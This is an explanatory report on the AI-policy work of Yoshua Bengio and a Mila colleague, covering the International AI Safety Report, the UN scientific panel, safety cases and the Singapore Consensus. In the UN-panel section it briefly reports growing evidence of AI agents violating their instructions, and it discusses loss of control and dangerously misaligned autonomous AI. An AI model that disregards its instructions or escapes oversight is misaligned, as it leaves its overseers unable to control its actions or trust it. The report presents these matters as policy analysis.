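The UK government commissioned the report, provides most of the Secretariat and owns the copyright. The institute that hosts the Secretariat also tests AI models for harmful capabilities, so it has some interest in other governments taking such risks seriously. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page describes the arrangement as temporary, until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

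Bengio also takes positions on policy. When the UK appointed him, The Logic's *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI* noted that he had urged Canadian lawmakers to pass the bill containing AIDA. He also signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the same month as the First Key Update.

Bengio answers the first concern by saying that the UK agreed to give the scientists complete independence, which he called important to him in the 2024 and 2025 forewords. The UK government also says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content, although both could comment on drafts. Under the 2024 rules, writers had to acknowledge disagreement among experts and be open about contributors' interests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, well known for their sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, contributed to the 2026 report, Narayanan as a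 senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer.

These safeguards protect the writers from governments better than they protect the report from its Chair, who chooses the writers and had the final say under the 2024 rules. The main check on him is printed dissent. Unlike the interim report, neither full edition has a "Differing views" section, though members could also dissent in footnotes. The finding that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control is some evidence in his favour, because a report written to support his campaigns would probably not have said so.

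Bengio's influence over the report's scope is harder to dismiss. A report can describe every risk fairly and still direct governments' attention towards the risks it covers, and the 2026 edition concentrates on those he campaigns about. The United States is also missing from the countries listed on the advisory panel in 2026, although it had a nominee in May 2024 and January 2025. Many of the leading AI companies are based there, so its absence weakens the report's claim to be an internationally shared assessment.

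### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. It first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings.

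The United Nations report is much broader than the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. It covers benefits as well as risks, and includes human rights, children's safety and the unequal distribution of AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, so most countries depend on systems they can't build or inspect. The panel left out military uses of AI.

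The panel's conclusions about frontier risk were similar to those of the earlier report. It also described an evidence dilemma and warned that the evidence might arrive too late to be useful. The panel had newer evidence that some developers had begun to restrict the release of models that exceeded their own risk thresholds, and growing evidence that AI agents were violating their instructions.

The agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because they have people in common besides their chair. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, for example, advised on the 2026 edition and sit on the UN panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on Bengio's earlier advisory panel.

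In its announcement, Mila says several members of its community contributed to the preliminary report, but it names only Bengio. The UN's lists of panel members, secretariat staff, drafting assistants and rapporteurs don't include Prud'homme or the four other Mila employees in the International AI Safety Report's Secretariat. Prud'homme may be one of the unnamed contributors, but no public record confirms it.

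## What policy ideas did the two put forward, and how far did they share them?

In their main joint policy text, a 2023 book chapter written with three colleagues, Bengio and Prud'homme argued that governments should fund socially useful AI that companies neglect. They did not discuss catastrophic risk from AI in the chapter. Bengio developed his proposals for frontier AI with other co-authors, and Prud'homme's published work is mostly about equality and human rights.

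### The joint chapter

Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi (2023) edited *Missing Links in AI Governance* for Mila and UNESCO. Its 18 chapters cover subjects such as Indigenous rights, independent audits of AI systems and autonomous weapons. Prud'homme and Bengio co-wrote the chapter *Innovation ecosystems for socially beneficial AI* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2023). Their co-authors were Allison Cohen and Amanda Leal, who worked in the AI for Humanity team that Prud'homme directed, and Noah Oder, a master's student. A notice in the book attributes all opinions to the authors, so the chapter's ideas belong to these five people and not to Mila.

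The five thought governments had concentrated on economic growth from AI and protection against its abuses. Neither goal leads a government to support AI that would help many people but earn little money. The five were mainly concerned about useful technology that nobody builds, though they also blamed the market for some bad products, such as a skin-cancer detector that worked poorly on dark skin.

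Their main example is antibiotics. Drug-resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019, yet companies have little reason to develop new drugs against them. Only a few patients have a resistant strain at first, and a drug that stops it from spreading also keeps its own market small. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria don't adapt to them, and antibiotics sell at low prices anyway. AI could make development faster and cheaper by searching through far more candidate molecules. However, companies keep their data secret, AI experts are scarce, and most university labs are too small for the work.

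The authors made seven recommendations. Governments should:

- teach AI skills at every level
- fund research through to its use in industry
- support centres of excellence
- close the funding gaps between early research and finished products
- help start-ups with social aims
- pay for valuable research that has no commercial appeal
- promote data sharing that protects privacy

For example, a government could require companies that win public AI contracts to publish the data they produce. For the most expensive research, governments could fund independent international organisations, which would plan further ahead than politicians usually can.

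Some of this advice would have benefited Mila, the authors' employer, which they named as an example of a research hub. They wanted governments to consult centres of excellence about neglected fields and to use those centres' experts to judge grant applications. This is a reason to be cautious about those recommendations, but not about the antibiotics example, which depends on how drug companies make money.

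The chapter mentions a drug-resistant microbe as a threat to the entire human species and proposes AI as part of the cure. It calls the regulation of harmful AI critically important but says it is not a contribution to that regulation. Mila and UNESCO invited proposals in 2021, and the chapter cites a Covid death toll from 2022, so most of it probably predates ChatGPT's release. Its silence on catastrophic AI risk is therefore weak evidence of what either man thought by 2023.

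### Bengio's proposals for frontier AI

Bengio and 24 co-authors set out a much stricter programme in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). Prud'homme was not a co-author.

They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They based the one-third figure on the size of the stakes, not on a calculation of research costs.

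Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, so the authors wanted rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. This is one way to handle the evidence dilemma, because a government can agree on a strict rule before knowing whether the rule will be needed. However, it is hard to tell when AI has reached those capabilities. The authors conceded that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out.

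For this reason they put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. A company claiming that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus, for example, would have to describe the ways this could happen, explain its safeguards, give its evidence and make claims specific enough for someone to disprove. Government experts and outside auditors would assess the argument. The auditors would have access to the model's inner workings from the start of development, far more than Bengio's proposed AIDA registry would have required. They expected safety cases to be politically acceptable even to people who doubt that AI will become very powerful, since a company can more easily show that a weak system is safe.

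Developers would also be legally responsible for harm they could have foreseen and prevented, including foreseeable harm from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour they can't predict. Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, or to stop it. The national bodies that enforce these rules would need technical experts and the power to act quickly, and they should avoid burdening small, predictable models and low-risk academic research.

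In both the joint chapter and the *Science* paper, the state has to change market incentives. In the chapter, this is because the pursuit of profit leaves useful drugs undeveloped, and in the paper, it is because competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety. Bengio kept the chapter's main idea after he turned to catastrophic risk, writing in June 2023 in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) that society should accelerate AI for social good. But in the chapter, international organisations would direct neglected research, whereas in the FAQ he wanted them, ideally, to control the most powerful AI systems. No published work shows Prud'homme supporting such control, or the licensing and liability rules.

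### Prud'homme's work on equality

Prud'homme's best-documented policy work is a project on gender equality and diversity in AI. According to IT for Change, a consultant on the project, he led it with Paola Ricaurte Quijano of the Tecnológico de Monterrey and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They worked under the Global Partnership on AI's responsible AI group, which Bengio led until 2022. The project consulted more than 200 people from over 50 countries, and its report, *Towards Substantive Equality in Artificial Intelligence*, came out in November 2024.

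*AI for everyone?* (2024), an essay on the OECD's website, summarises the recommendations. Mila republished it under Prud'homme's name, but the OECD's profile of Ricaurte Quijano also lists it among her publications, so its ideas are best credited to both Prud'homme and Ricaurte Quijano.

They argued that AI systems reflect the unequal societies that produce their data, and can make that inequality worse. They thought marginalised groups should help design the systems and decide how governments regulate them, not just be invited to discussions about AI. One of their examples is Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, a Mila programme that helps Indigenous people start careers in the field. They also wanted people to have a right to information about AI systems and legal remedies when a system harms them. Their proposals called for governments to assess AI's effects on human rights and set standards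 for the AI they buy.

The essay does not discuss AI-assisted weapons or loss of control. Some of its methods resemble Bengio's, which would also let outsiders examine AI systems and hold companies accountable. But Bengio's strictest rules would cover only the few most powerful systems, while an equality policy must also cover ordinary programs, such as those that screen job applicants.

His other roles fit the same interests. According to SCAI, he sits on the boards of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and a Quebec observatory on inequality, and is vice-president of Legal Aid Montreal. He also worked on AI training and skills for the UN's Broadband Commission and helped organise a workshop, *Missing Links in AI Governance* (2022), at the IGF, a UN forum.

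Little is on record about Prud'homme's views on frontier AI. In April 2023 he discussed the pause letter and Mila's letter for AIDA on the Canadaland podcast episode *(Détours) Robots vs Humanité*, but the episode's description lists only the subjects, not his opinions. In August 2025, Legal Tech News quoted him rejecting "the narrative that AI belongs to just a few people". The article's headline, *Are We Up to the Challenge of Taming Advanced AI?*, also quotes an unnamed researcher who saw "no certainty" of success, but nothing identifies that person as Prud'homme.

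Prud'homme's remark about ownership is the clearest sign of a concern he shares with Bengio. In their joint chapter, they had warned that a shortage of AI skills was concentrating wealth and power. Bengio has since gone further, telling The Logic that whoever controls AI could come to dominate the world.

### The Singapore Consensus

Both men contributed to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a document about technical safety research. It came out of a conference held on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Bengio was on the eight-person committee that produced the first draft, which the organisers revised over several rounds after participants commented on it. Prud'homme is listed among the many individual contributors, who took part in a personal capacity, but there is no record of what he suggested.

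The document sorts safety research into three areas. Take a chatbot that might help someone make a biological weapon:

- **Risk assessment** would measure how much help it gives and how likely serious harm is. This area includes research on more precise measurements, and on ways for outside auditors to test a model without exposing the company's secrets.
- **Development** covers how to build a system that behaves as intended. Researchers have to specify what the chatbot should refuse to do, design it accordingly and verify that it meets the specification.
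- **Control** begins once the system is in use. It includes monitoring the chatbot for misuse, intervening when necessary and helping society withstand the harm that still occurs.

Together, the three areas form layers of defence. The contributors also looked for research that rival companies and countries could share, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. This approach suits Prud'homme's interest in multilateral work. But the document excludes AI policy research, so his name on it does not show that he supports licensing or any other law.

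Bengio was on the steering committee for the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), but Prud'homme is not among its listed contributors. The 2026 edition added resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Research in this area includes repairing software vulnerabilities faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

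### Do catastrophic risks distract from present harms?

Some critics object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, including the marginalised groups in Prud'homme's work. In his FAQ, Bengio called this a very important point but rejected the idea that people must choose between the two concerns. He compared ignoring future risks because of present harms to ignoring future sea-level rise because climate change already causes droughts. For an overview of AI's social effects centred on human rights, he referred readers to "our recent work with the UN". He may have meant the UNESCO book, which had come out three months earlier, but the phrase is too vague to be sure.

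He gave three reasons why work on one problem helps with the other. Both problems need regulators, audits and tests for harm. Discrimination and loss of control are both cases of AI failing to follow society's values. And fear of extinction had made politicians more interested in regulating AI, which he thought had helped efforts to address present harms more than any earlier effort had.

The first reason is only partly convincing. Lower emissions reduce both droughts and sea-level rise, but a licence for the largest AI models would do nothing about a small, biased hiring program. The third reason was optimistic in Canada's case, where AIDA failed despite the new attention. Attention is also limited, as the narrower scope of the 2026 International AI Safety Report illustrates. However, the *Science* paper proposed spending a third of AI budgets on research that included ways to reduce bias,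 so the proposal covered present harms too.

Another version of the objection is that extinction is too uncertain to deserve much weight. In reply, Bengio suggested breaking the question into four probabilities. A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. If so, B is the chance that someone deliberately uses it for a catastrophic goal, and C is the chance that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that existing defences then prevent a catastrophe. The overall risk is roughly:

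P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>)(1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>)

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. For illustration, if A is 50%, B 20%, C 30% and D 60%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.4, or about 9%. With A at 5%, it falls below 1%. The formula assumes that B and C are independent, and people have to estimate the probabilities themselves, but it helps them find out where they disagree. Bengio argues that even a small risk matters when the possible loss is so large.

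Bengio also sees democracy as part of safety. He argued in an interview with TIME that a dictator surrounded by yes-men would probably handle existential risk badly. This brings him closer to Prud'homme's subject, human rights, though he values them partly as protection against catastrophe. The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs considers both kinds of risk. In UN News (2026), Maria Ressa warned that lies spread by AI could destroy democracy, while Bengio warned that science can't yet guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

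### The charge of a funded campaign

Critics also suspect that the warnings are motivated more by money than by evidence. Non-profits did organise the letters and statements that Bengio signed, and donors gave LawZero its first funds. In his FAQ, Bengio responded to a related charge, that talk of superhuman AI is hype that serves a few experts and companies. He said he was not sure such AI was near and hoped it was decades away, and noted that more than 100 professors had signed the extinction statement. Those signatures are weak evidence against the charge, because a well-organised campaign would collect them too.

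Bengio's policies better address the concern about companies, since the largest developers would bear most of the cost of safety cases and liability. Licensing could still favour those developers over smaller rivals, because they can more easily afford to comply. Bengio acknowledged this danger in general terms, writing that safety rules must not add to an unfair concentration of power.

According to The Logic, he has also blamed industry lobbying for governments' loss of interest in regulation, citing Leading the Future, a US political committee that started in August 2025 with over US$100 million. That funding shows many in the industry oppose strict rules, but it doesn't settle whether donors have influenced the warnings. The claims can be tested regardless of who funds them. Prud'homme has made no known public reply to the charge.

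### Mila's wider agenda

Mila's policy work covers much more than catastrophic risk. In February 2024 it held a conference on human rights in AI governance, according to Mila's *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion*. The programme for its first AI policy conference, in January 2026, listed Prud'homme as giving the opening and closing remarks and moderating a panel. Speakers discussed children's use of chatbots, Indigenous data and the workers who label data for AI companies, according to Mila's *First AI Policy Conference at Mila* (2026). The programme also included a session on AI's use of energy and water, which its organisers contrasted with the usual emphasis on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

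Mila's open-source AI initiative of September 2026 is another sign of this breadth, not of a dispute with Bengio. In the FAQ, Bengio wanted scientists to keep sharing code and results in areas that do not endanger the public. He thought society should consider withholding the code and parameters of large general systems that someone could turn into weapons. It is hard to decide which systems belong in that group, especially as the 2026 Singapore Consensus put models that anyone can download only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.
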